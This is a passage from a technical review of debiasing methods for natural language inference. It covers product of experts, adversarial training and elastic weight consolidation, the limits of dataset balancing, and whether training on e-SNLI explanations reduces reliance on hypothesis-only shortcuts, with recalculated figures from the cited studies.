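Re-weighting does badly on the second version because the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 50% for nearly every example, so the examples get nearly equal weights. Product of experts can still use the bias-only model's information that one label is unlikely.

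The third version violates the independence assumption. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to offset the bias-only model by assigning too little probability to the label named by the first token, an average of 22.5% instead of the 33% an unbiased model would have given. The "learned mixin" avoids this by raising p_bias to a power g that the main model computes for each example. When the first token was unreliable, g fell to zero, so the bias-only model had no effect.

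The learned mixin scored much higher than product of experts on VQA-CP, a visual question-answering test where answer frequencies differ between the training and test data. Product of experts raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%, while the learned mixin reached 48.7%. Adding a penalty that keeps g from shrinking too far raised this to 52.1%, but Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test set, so that figure is probably too high.

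### Removing the bias from the representation

Adversarial training tries to remove the cue from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis, whereas product of experts changes what the model gains from the cue. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) attached a second classifier to InferSent's hypothesis encoder. This classifier learns to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The encoder receives the classifier's gradient with the sign reversed, so it learns to make that prediction harder.

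Their companion paper gives a reason for this design. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, start from the idea of predicting the premise from the hypothesis and label, a task that no hypothesis-only shortcut can solve. Bayes' rule turns this into

log p(premise | label, hypothesis) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis) + constant

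if the premise and hypothesis are independent when the label is unknown. Training should therefore reward the full-input prediction and penalise the hypothesis-only one.

On SNLI, accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%, but it fell from 68.0% to 66.3% on the hard subset, where a less biased model should improve. Belinkov and colleagues then froze the hypothesis encoder and trained a new classifier on its output. This classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, so the training had worked against the original adversarial classifier without removing the label information from the encoder's output. The approach did help on other datasets. In the companion paper, adversarially trained models beat the baseline on 9 of 12 target datasets.

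Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues object that removing the information a hypothesis-only model uses is partly the wrong goal, since inference requires some of that information too. A model that can't tell whether the hypothesis contains "sleeping" can't check it against a premise about a man on a skateboard. Product of experts avoids this problem because it leaves the information in place. As a result, a representation can still contain a cue, and *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that the cue can become more accessible even as the model's answers depend on it less.

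### Further training on a small corrected set

When Thorne and Vlachos trained BERT further on about 700 symmetric pairs, it followed the evidence much better but lost 8 points on ordinary FEVER. They reduced this loss with elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change the weights that matter most for the original task:

loss = loss on the new pairs + Σ over i of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

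Here θᵢ* is a weight's value after the original training, θᵢ is its current value, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on the original data are to that weight. If Fᵢ is ten times as large for one weight as for another, the same change adds ten times as much to the penalty. Weights that hardly affect the model's predictions on FEVER are therefore penalized little when they change.

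| BERT, accuracy (%) | FEVER | Symmetric test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 86.9 | 74.8 |
| New pairs mixed into the FEVER training data | 86.9 | 79.2 |
| Further training | 78.8 | 87.1 |
| Further training, all weights protected equally | 79.9 | 86.7 |
| Further training with elastic weight consolidation | 82.2 | 85.1 |

The protection restores 3.4 of the 8.1 points lost and gives up 2 of the 12.3 points gained. Thorne and Vlachos also combined further training with product of experts, which improved both scores. The main limitation is that the new training and test pairs come from the same small project, so BERT may have partly learned their style. Further training also requires someone to write the pairs, while product of experts doesn't.

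### A small study from April 2026

Aby Mathew's *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* applies debiasing to ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter language model. Mathew trained it on all 549,367 usable SNLI training pairs for two passes, which took about three hours on one graphics card, and tested it on 9,824 pairs. The bias-only model was another ELECTRA-small that was given only the hypotheses.

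Accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% with ordinary training to 89.1% with debiasing. Mathew measured reliance on the bias with "bias agreement", the share of test pairs on which the main model gives the same label as the hypothesis-only model. Bias agreement fell from 49.85% to 45.0%.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two models also agree when both are right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The 57.7% figure can't be correct here, because models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% would both be right on at least 46.8% of the pairs, which is more than the 45.0% agreement. If the accuracy is 45.8%, a main model whose errors had nothing to do with the bias would agree with the hypothesis-only model on roughly 44% of the pairs. The agreement above that baseline therefore fell from about 6 points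 to about 1, a better result than it appears from the raw percentages.

Mathew's method weights each example by 1/confidence^1.5, where confidence is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for *any* label. This is not really product of experts, because it never multiplies the two models' probabilities. In the toy dataset, all 80 negated claims would receive the same weight, including the 20 exceptions, so contradictions would still have 75% of the total weight on negated claims. The cue would count for less overall but would be just as misleading. Debiased focal loss, by contrast, gives the exceptions more weight because it uses the probability of the correct label.

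The reported weights don't fit the formula either. An example with a confidence of 0.38 has ten times the weight of one with 0.91, but the formula gives a factor of 3.7. The bias-only model is also weak. Other models have reached about 70% on SNLI without the premise, so this one must miss many of the artefacts.

Mathew reports 82.7% against 78.9% on 150 test pairs that combine negation with high word overlap, a difference of about six pairs. Mathew labels the comparison of different exponents "simulated" and reports no repeated runs or results on the hard subset. Overall accuracy could stay the same if the model lost as many easy pairs as it gained hard ones. The study suggests that a small model can agree less with one hypothesis-only model with almost no loss of accuracy, but not that it has become better at using the premise.

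### Biases nobody has identified

Product of experts removes only the bias that its bias-only model captures. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested this with HANS, a set of inference pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. For example, "The president advised the doctor" doesn't entail "The doctor advised the president". Debiasing BERT against hypothesis wording changed its score on HANS from 61.9% to 60.4%, which is within the variation between runs. Adding a second bias-only model for word overlap raised the score to 68.0% and kept most of the gain on the hard subset. This worked only because the researchers knew about both shortcuts.

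One method uses a weak model to find examples that don't fit the bias. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, trained a simple classifier that ignores word order and collected the examples it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. In MultiNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions contain a word such as "not" or "never", compared with 10.4% of other examples. Among the collected examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%, so selecting them removed the link between these words and contradiction without anyone having to identify it first.

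They trained BERT on all of MultiNLI and then again on these 63,390 examples. Its score on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while extra training on the same number of random examples gave only 63.6%. The method still depends on shortcuts being easier to learn than the real task, so it would miss a subtle shortcut that only a large model can find. The collected examples also presumably include some with wrong labels.

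### Lower scores on the ordinary test

Clark and colleagues concede that debiasing usually lowers accuracy somewhat on data like the training set. Part of this loss is harmless, since the same shortcuts work on an ordinary test set. But their method also reduces the amount of useful training data. An example that the bias-only model solves contributes little to the main model's training, even if its premise and hypothesis would have been useful for learning inference.

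Assuming the hard subset is a third of the SNLI test set, InferSent's accuracy on the easy part falls from about 92% to 84% with product of experts and to 74% with focal loss. Focal loss makes accuracy almost equal on the easy and hard parts, although even an unbiased model should do worse on the hard part because more of the labels there are doubtful. Focal loss has probably overcorrected, as it does on the toy data.

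Stronger models lose less accuracy with these methods. BERT loses only 0.4 points on SNLI when trained with product of experts. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also cite confidence regularisation, which softens a trained teacher model's predictions on biased examples. It reaches 69.1% on HANS and 84.3% on MultiNLI, where it is only 0.1 points below ordinary BERT.

### What balancing can't remove

The most general objection is to balancing data at all. Gardner and colleagues assume that no single word should predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that the same reasoning applies to combinations of words. In their example of four film verdicts, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise the pairs. It will then get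 "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good".

Balancing all the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. Neither digit alone predicts the output, but together they determine it. If each pair of digits occurred equally often with both outputs, no model could learn the function. They leave open whether some amount of balancing is neither too little nor too much.

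For tasks with evidence, bias removal at least has a natural stopping point. The label should be predictable from the claim and evidence together but not from the claim alone. FEVER's symmetric set has this structure, which removes claim-only bias without removing the signal, though it doesn't guarantee reasoning, as Feng and colleagues' code words showed.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that balancing can destroy useful knowledge. A person asked who the US president is, with no date given, assumes the question is about the present. A model needs similar defaults, such as assuming that people are happy to receive a gift, and it would not learn these from perfectly balanced data. Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) reaches the related conclusion that nearly every feature of a text correlates with the label, and that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge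 of the subject.

In product of experts, too, a BERT claim-only model may combine give-away phrases with remembered facts in its predictions, so the main model gains little in training from learning either. That suits a system that must follow the supplied evidence, but not one that sometimes has to answer without any. A claim-only model with random word vectors, like the one Schuster and colleagues used on FEVER, would mainly target the wording.

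Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations and improves generalisation. But they would put more effort into training data with negation, sarcasm and other contexts that change a word's meaning, and into models that can decline to answer. When they gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier an ambiguous sentence about a film that was a "great surprise", it answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence. An option to decline is not enough by itself. FEVER has included a "not enough info" label from the start, yet models can still predict its labels from the claims alone.

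They also suggest training on far fewer examples, so that a model is exposed to fewer of the annotators' habits. DeBERTa scored high on the symmetric set after training on only 32 FEVER claims, which supports this, although it had also trained on SNLI and MultiNLI.

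## e-SNLI: explaining a label without seeing the premise

Researchers can train a model to give a reason along with each label instead of penalising a shortcut. They hope that a shortcut may produce the right label but not a good reason. A model can predict "contradiction" from the word "sleeping", but its explanation has to include what the man is doing instead, which only the premise states.

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected the data to try this by having 6,325 crowd workers explain the labels of SNLI's pairs. They collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. The workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. For the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", a worker wrote, "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching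 it."

### Highlighting, filtering and errors

Workers first highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, then wrote a sentence that used at least half of them. Highlighted words are an extractive rationale, and a written-out reason is a free-text one. The rules depended on the label:

| Label | Words to highlight | What a correct explanation covers |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one in the premise | every part of the hypothesis that the premise doesn't repeat |
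| Contradiction | at least one in each sentence | at least one conflict |
| Neutral | only words in the hypothesis | at least one detail that the premise leaves open |

Camburu and colleagues also wanted explanations that make sense on their own. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women."

Some workers saved effort by pasting both sentences into a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched the dataset for explanations within a few edits of such templates and had workers replace them, 11% of the total. They also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and reported an error rate of 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction. These figures are inconsistent, because SNLI's labels are about equally common, so the overall rate should be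 close to the average of the three, 12.1%. For it to be 9.62%, fewer than one in five of the sampled explanations would have to be for entailment.

### The hypothesis-only experiment

Camburu and colleagues then trained a recurrent network to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone. They separately trained the same kind of encoder to predict the label. On the first 100 test examples, the label model got 66 right. The explanations scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for those that gave some of the required points. Camburu and colleagues conclude that getting explanations right from spurious cues is about ten times harder than getting labels right.

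The factor of ten is too high, because random guessing gets a third of the labels right and almost no explanations. By the formula used earlier for SNLI, an accuracy of 66% means the wording reveals the label for about 49% of examples. The gap between 49% and 7% is still far too large to be chance, even with only 100 examples.

To get from this result to a model that uses the evidence, one needs an argument with roughly these steps:

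1. A correct explanation needs information from the premise.
2. Training rewards correct explanations.
3. A model trained on explanations therefore learns to use the premise.
4. Its label will then depend on the premise too.

The hypothesis-only experiment bears directly only on the claim that explanations need the premise, and later work has weakened even that.

### How much an explanation needs the premise

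Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, remark that e-SNLI's explanations are mostly independent of the premise, and give "A dog is an animal" as an example. To write that explanation, a model still has to read or guess that the premise mentions a dog. For neutral pairs, it may not need any detail from the premise. Given the hypothesis "the couple is married", it can write "not all couples are married" and be right whenever the premise doesn't settle whether they are. The annotation rules encouraged such explanations, because workers could highlight only hypothesis words for neutral pairs.

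In *INTERACTION*, Yu, Cristea and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a small Transformer trained from scratch. They graded explanations for the same 100 examples and gave partial credit in the same way. The table compares their results with those from 2018. For the scores with both sentences, it uses Camburu and colleagues' closest models.

| Score out of 100 | Hypothesis only | Premise and hypothesis |
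|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues, labels | 66 | 80 |
| Camburu and colleagues, explanations | 6.83 | 49.8 |
| Yu and colleagues, labels (whole test set) | 65.43 | 78.98 |
| Yu and colleagues, explanations | 42.87 | 57.45 |

The tenfold gap no longer appears, but Yu and colleagues still see a benefit, because the Transformer kept 83% of its label accuracy without the premise but only 75% of its explanation score. However, the label accuracy includes lucky guesses, and random guessing alone would score 33.3%. Above that baseline, the label score fell from 45.6 points to 32.1, so the model kept only 70% of it. By this measure, the Transformer relied on the premise no more for its explanations than for its labels.

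Why the hypothesis-only explanations scored six times higher than in 2018 is unclear. Generous grading alone is an unlikely reason, since the scores with both sentences are fairly close. The Transformer can look back at individual words of the hypothesis while it writes, whereas the 2018 network had to work from a single summary of the sentence, and this may have helped. Yu and colleagues also graded only one of their three training runs. (One sentence in their paper describes the model as seeing only the premise, apparently a slip for the hypothesis.)

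Neither network had been pretrained on other text. In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with GPT-2, a pretrained text generator, on a version of e-SNLI in which a photograph replaces the caption. GPT-2 received the hypothesis and the correct label but no image. Crowd workers who could see the photograph judged that 46.8% of GPT-2's explanations supported the label, compared with 78.7% of human-written ones. The best version that also received information from the image reached only 47.5%.

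This test is easier than the original, because GPT-2 knew the correct label and Marasović and colleagues left out the neutral pairs, whose labels contained many errors. Image information raised the score for contradictions from 46.9% to as much as 61.0% but lowered it for entailments, a difference not visible in the overall average. Marasović and colleagues attribute the entailment result to the data, because the workers wrote their explanations for captions, which can mention details a model would not pick out from the photograph.

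No one appears to have published the same experiment with a current large language model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses e-SNLI, but it has models explain an answer by editing the input so that the answer should change. Its faithfulness score rises from 0.198 for the smallest LLaMA model to 0.885 for the largest, and from 0.514 to 0.936 for Qwen models. However, a model can score high while relying on a shortcut. If a model answers "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping", removing that word will change its answer, and the edit will faithfully explain an answer that the model reached for a bad reason.

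### What the training rewards

Nobody grades the explanations during training. The model learns to give a high probability to the sentence that a worker wrote, one word at a time. In Camburu and colleagues' joint model, which produces a label and an explanation, the quantity to minimise is

L = α × L_label + (1 − α) × L_explanation

where L_explanation adds up the negative log-probabilities of all the words in the worker's explanation. They tried different values of α and chose 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy.

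In the explanation "just because the couple is hand in hand doesn't mean they are married", only "hand in hand" has to come from the premise. The other 10 words are in the hypothesis or belong to a stock phrase for neutral pairs, so a model can learn to predict most of them without the premise. It gets credit for these words even if it writes something false in place of "hand in hand".

Camburu and colleagues' results show that a model's explanations can resemble human ones without being correct. They measured this similarity with BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. The joint model's explanations scored 22.40 against the workers' explanations, almost the same as the workers' explanations scored against each other (22.51). Yet when the joint model had the label right, only 34.68% of its explanations were correct.

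A NIPS reviewer of *e-SNLI* (2018) was concerned that training on the explanations could reinforce the artefacts in SNLI instead of discouraging their use, because the explanations correlate heavily with the labels.

### Predicting first, then explaining

The joint model builds on InferSent. An encoder turns the two sentences into a list of numbers, a classifier picks the label from these numbers, and a second network writes an explanation from the same numbers and the label. Camburu and colleagues call this predict-then-explain setup PredictAndExplain. They compare it with explain-then-predict, in which the label comes from the explanation alone. In one version of explain-then-predict, the explanation network can also attend to individual words of the two sentences.

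| Model | Label accuracy (%) | Correct explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent without explanations | 84.01 | – |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96 | 34.68 |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59 | 49.8 |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71 | 64.27 |

Learning to explain left the joint model's label accuracy unchanged. Its use of the premise may still have changed, since losses on easy examples could offset gains on hard ones. But the gain on other datasets was negligible too. On MultiNLI, without further training, the joint model scored 57.16% and ordinary InferSent 57.00%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also found, using T5, that explanations didn't reduce accuracy, but concluded that existing methods "struggle to learn from human explanations".

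The joint model's design helps explain this. Training on explanations changes the encoder but not the classifier that picks the label. The encoder may therefore preserve more of the premise for the explanation while the classifier keeps using "sleeping". During training, the explanation network also receives the correct label as its first word, so its training doesn't depend on how the classifier would have reached that label.

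Of the 100 graded examples, the joint model labelled 80 correctly, and its explanations for those 80 scored about 28 out of 80 points. A small network may use the premise properly and still write badly, so the 52 lost points are not all evidence of shortcuts. But they do show that a correct label doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, training on explanations raised label accuracy from 78.98% to 83.42% in the best case, but the model with the most accurate labels had the worst explanations of the three they compared.

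Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, consider it possible that a large model learns to label and to explain as separate tasks. They tested whether noise in the input damaged T5's labels and explanations to a similar degree, and whether the same input words influenced both. Labels and explanations were well associated on both tests, which is evidence against two separate processes. But a model that derived both from the hypothesis alone could pass the same tests, so the results are not evidence that T5 uses the premise.

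### Explaining first, then predicting

Explain-then-predict seems to close this gap, since the model has to predict the label from its explanation. In 2018 it produced the most correct explanations, though its label accuracy was about 2 points lower. Camburu and colleagues see this as a reason to trust more that a correct label was reached for the right reasons.

In *NILE* (2020), Kumar and Talukdar repeated the method with pretrained models, using GPT-2 to write the explanations and RoBERTa to choose the labels. Label accuracy rose to 86.2%, and 71.2 of 100 explanations were correct on average. A comparison system that chose the label first did better, with 91.5% label accuracy and an average of 81.4 correct explanations.

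A more basic problem is that an explanation's phrasing can reveal its label. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the workers' explanations alone, and it predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test set. In a version of this test by Wiegreffe and colleagues, T5 reached 97.67%, compared with roughly 91% from the premise and hypothesis. Hase and colleagues, who also estimate about 97%, don't consider this a fault. A good explanation should point to its conclusion, but some sound explanations fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" can explain both why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park" and why it contradicts "nobody is in the park."

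The phrasing of the explanations probably accounts for much of the classifier's success. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues list typical forms, such as "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs, "X implies Y" for entailments and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions. The earlier filter had removed only explanations that copied whole sentences into such forms, so other explanations that used the forms remained.

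Kumar and Talukdar argue that explain-then-predict therefore still decides on the label first. The network that writes the explanation has to choose a label in order to select the form of the explanation, and the classifier only has to recognise that form. Nothing prevents the first network from choosing the label by a shortcut. It could begin with "One cannot" because the hypothesis contains "sleeping", then complete the sentence with another activity from the premise. The explanation would be correct and would use the premise, but the label wouldn't depend on the premise.

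Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues found cases in which the model's reasons were plainly wrong. Given a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the explain-then-predict model with attention accepted the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow" because snowboarding is done outside, but rejected "The guy is outside" because snowboarding is not done outside. Starting from SNLI's 9,824 test examples, they found an estimated 443 pairs of contradictory explanations with realistic hypotheses.

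Kumar and Talukdar also tested whether the content of an explanation matters to the label. Their system, NILE, generates three explanations for each pair, one for each label, and a second model chooses between them given the premise and hypothesis. They replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label from another pair. Accuracy fell only from about 91.6% to between 88.1% and 89.6%, so the second model made little use of the explanations' content.

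Adding mismatched explanations to the training data as wrong answers changed this. Accuracy with the matching explanations stayed at about 91%, while accuracy with random ones fell to between 31.6% and 35.3%, close to chance. The second model had learned to check whether an explanation belonged to its pair, but only after training that directly penalised mismatches.

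## Free-text explanations: two experiments with opposite headlines

The e-SNLI experiments did not directly measure whether explanation training makes a model rely less on the wording of the hypothesis. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that explanations often made models more dependent on shortcuts when training data was plentiful. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. The two experiments differ enough that both results may be correct.

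### Label first, on ordinary SNLI data

Ross and colleagues trained two sizes each of the text-generating models BART, T5 and GPT-2, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained each model on 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI examples, once with labels only and once with e-SNLI's explanations as well. The explanation came after the label. For example, if the premise says a couple is playing in the tide with their son and the hypothesis says the family is sitting down to dinner, the model should write "contradiction" and then explain that the family can't do both at once. Because the model gives the label first, explanations can affect it only through what the model learns in training. In the runs with explanations, each example also appeared a second time with only its label, because this had worked better in early trials.

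The most direct test of hypothesis-only bias used the hard subset that Gururangan and colleagues released, made up of the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The table shows the change in accuracy on this subset, in percentage points, when explanations were added. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and a dash marks a change of less than about 0.9 points.

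| Training examples | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | – | – | −1.3 | −2.1 | – | – |
| T5-base | – | −0.9 | −2.1 | −1.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | – | +1.1 | +1.0 | – | −0.9 | – |
| BART-large | +1.6 | +1.5 | – | – | – | – |
| T5-large | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 large | +1.8 | – | +1.9 | – | – | −1.2 |

All the gains of a point or more come from BART-large and the two GPT-2 models, with at most 5,000 examples. These effects are small compared with the effect of adding data. Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000, without explanations, raised accuracy on the same subset by 9 to 27 points, depending on the model.

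A gain on the hard subset may also reflect higher accuracy everywhere rather than less reliance on the hypothesis. With 1,000 examples, explanations raised BART-large's accuracy by 1.6 points on the hard subset and by 1.1 on the whole test set. If the hard subset is a third of the test set, accuracy on the rest rose by about 0.8 points, and the accuracy gap between the two parts shrank only from 16.3 to 15.6 points.

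The losses are better evidence that the models' reliance on the hypothesis changed. T5-base with 5,000 examples lost 2.1 points on the hard subset but 0.8 overall, so its accuracy on the easier pairs fell by only about 0.2. BART-base with 10,000 examples shows nearly the same pattern. We would expect these results if explanation training had made the two models rely slightly more on the hypothesis.

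### Other measures of reliance

Ross and colleagues also built their own hard subset. They computed Gardner and colleagues' z statistic for the words in SNLI's training pairs and treated a word as an artefact of a label if z was above 2. This gave 3,496 artefacts, including "sleeping" for contradiction and "for" for neutral. They also counted high word overlap between premise and hypothesis as an artefact of entailment. In 333 test pairs the artefacts pointed only to wrong labels, and in 76 they pointed only to the right one. The words could be in the premise as well as the hypothesis, so this test is less specific to hypothesis-only bias.

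With 1,000 examples, explanations raised both GPT-2 models' accuracy on the 333 hard pairs by 3.6 points, but with 10,000 they lowered BART-base's accuracy by 4.5 points. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard pairs also measures reliance. Explanations reduced it from 36.1 to 27.6 points for GPT-2 large with 1,000 examples and increased it from 8.8 to 13.5 points for BART-base with 100,000. Small changes in the gap mean little, because there are only 76 easy pairs and one changed answer among them moves it by 1.3 points.

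The results for T5 depend on the test. With explanations, T5-base scored 2 to 5 points lower on HANS, which tests for word-overlap shortcuts, with every amount of data up to 50,000 examples. For T5-large, explanations narrowed the gap between scores on easy and hard pairs by about 2 points with 5,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples. GPT-2 large gained 2 to 3 points on HANS at every data size. However, all six models scored only 50 to 64% on HANS without explanations, and guessing gives 50%.

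Another test used SNLI pairs that people had edited to change the label, much as Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises. On these pairs, explanations raised BART-large's score by up to 2.6 points. They raised T5-base's score by 1.5 points with 1,000 examples but lowered it by 1.2 points with 100,000.

### Mismatched explanations

Writing an explanation might help simply because it gives the model more to learn, which could prevent overfitting. To check this, Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations in the training data so that they no longer fitted their examples. With 1,000 examples, accuracy on the hypothesis-only hard subset changed as follows, compared with labels only:

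| Model | Matching explanations | Mismatched explanations |
|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.2 | −5.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | +0.6 | −3.7 |
| BART-large | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| T5-large | −0.1 | −0.8 |

Mismatched explanations hurt performance, so adding text is not enough to improve it. HANS was an exception: T5-large gained 3 points with mismatched explanations and lost 1 point with matching ones.

Ross and colleagues also compared kinds of explanation on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset without passages. Its artefacts are words in the answer options, such as "fountain", which appears in correct options unusually often. Explanations of why the right option is right raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard questions by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options are wrong lowered it by 3.7. They conclude that the content of an explanation matters, not its length, because explanations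 of the wrong options still lowered accuracy when cut to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words). But these explanations average only 60 tokens, so most were probably not shortened. The ranking also differed for GPT-2 medium, which gained most from explanations that covered both the right and the wrong options.

### Explanation first, with a planted cue

Ludan and colleagues put the explanation before the label and planted the shortcut themselves. Their version of e-SNLI has two labels, entailment and non-entailment. They picked 1,000 training examples such that every entailed pair had a certain feature and no other pair did. The feature was one of these:

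- The input is longer than the median.
- The first verb is in the present tense.
- The first noun is plural.
- The input belongs to one of two groups that a clustering program formed from similar texts.

They then tested the model on 500 ordinary examples, where the feature barely predicts the label. A model that relies only on the feature gets about half of these right. For comparison, they also trained each model on 1,000 ordinary examples with no planted cue. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two models' test scores.

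Their second measure is the correlation between the feature and the model's answers:

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a and b are the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers when the feature is present, and c and d are the corresponding numbers when it is absent. If the feature is present in half the inputs and the model answers "yes" half the time, r equals 2s − 1, where s is the share of answers that match the feature ("yes" when it is present, "no" when it is absent). A correlation of 0.5 then means 75% of answers match, compared with 50% if the answers and the feature are unrelated.

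The main results are averages over the four features for the largest version of GPT-3. CREAK contains claims to judge as true or false, SBIC contains social media posts to judge as offensive or not, and ComVE contains pairs of sentences from which to pick the one that makes sense.

| Dataset | Accuracy without a cue (%): labels only | With explanations | Accuracy drop: labels only | With explanations | Correlation with cue: labels only | With explanations |
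|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 89.2 | 20.3 | 4.9 | 0.494 | 0.179 |
| CREAK | 84.2 | 85.0 | 15.1 | 6.0 | 0.540 | 0.232 |
| SBIC | 79.0 | 75.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 0.363 | 0.161 |
| ComVE | 97.0 | 95.6 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 0.140 | 0.095 |

(The running text of the paper gives a drop of 3.8 points for CREAK with explanations, but the abstract agrees with the table.)

A smaller drop in accuracy can partly reflect a lower starting point. On SBIC, explanations reduced the drop by 6.5 points, but only 2.5 of those points came from higher accuracy with a planted cue. The other 4 came from lower accuracy without the cue. On e-SNLI, explanations helped by either measure, raising average accuracy with a planted cue from 71.4% to 84.4%.

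Ludan and colleagues don't report repeated runs, and their scores for the same condition vary between experiments. With the clustering feature on e-SNLI, GPT-3 scored 70.6% without explanations and 89.2% with them in the main experiment, but 61.4% and 79.8% in a later one. The gain from explanations was similar both times (18.6 and 18.4 points), which makes it more believable than the individual scores.

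Explanations did not overcome every cue. When all the offensive posts in SBIC's training data contained an @ sign, explanations lowered the correlation only from 0.991 to 0.915, and GPT-3 scored below 43% with or without them. The @ sign is probably an unusually easy cue to learn because it is a single character.

They also tried mismatched explanations, swapping them only between examples with the same label. Averaged over e-SNLI and CREAK, these raised accuracy by 2.9 points compared with labels only, while matching explanations raised it by 10.3. They guess that having to write anything at all distracts the model from the cue. Explanations that GPT-3 wrote, starting from ten human-written ones, worked almost as well as human explanations.

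### The cost for small models

Ludan and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models. These are the results on e-SNLI:

| Model | Parameters | No cue (%): labels only | With explanations | Planted cue (%): labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 110 million | 85.6 | 46.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 86.6 | 55.6 | 68.2 | 45.2 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 86.8 | 72.7 | 63.9 | 59.6 |
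| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 billion | 88.0 | 76.4 | 59.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 billion | 90.4 | 86.0 | 65.1 | 67.4 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13 billion | 91.4 | 88.2 | 70.0 | 80.7 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |

Explanations made BART-base much more robust by the accuracy-drop measure, reducing its drop from 30.6 points to 2.1. But its accuracy without a cue was already below 50%, so it couldn't fall much further. Correlation with the cue has the same weakness as a measure, because random answers don't correlate with the cue either. When a cue was present, explanations raised e-SNLI accuracy only for models with at least 2.7 billion parameters, and the gain was large only for the two biggest.

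### Comparing the two designs

| | Ross and colleagues | Ludan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Order | label, then explanation | explanation, then label |
| Training examples | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1,000, with some tests at 4,000 |
| Shortcut | many natural cues, each imperfect | usually one planted cue that is always right in training |
| Model size | 140 to 774 million parameters | 110 million to 175 billion |
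| Labels for SNLI pairs | three | two |

The strength of the cue probably explains much of the disagreement. Ludan and colleagues varied it for the clustering feature on e-SNLI by adding exceptions to the training data:

| Correlation between cue and label in training | 1,000 examples (%): labels only | With explanations | Change | 4,000 examples (%): labels only | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
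| 0.2 | 91.4 | 86.8 | −4.6 | 94.4 | 89.8 | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | 85.8 | 82.8 | −3.0 | 90.8 | 90.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 84.2 | 87.0 | +2.8 | 88.4 | 89.8 | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | 81.0 | 86.8 | +5.8 | 83.2 | 91.0 | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | 61.4 | 79.8 | +18.4 | 58.8 | 87.6 | +28.8 |

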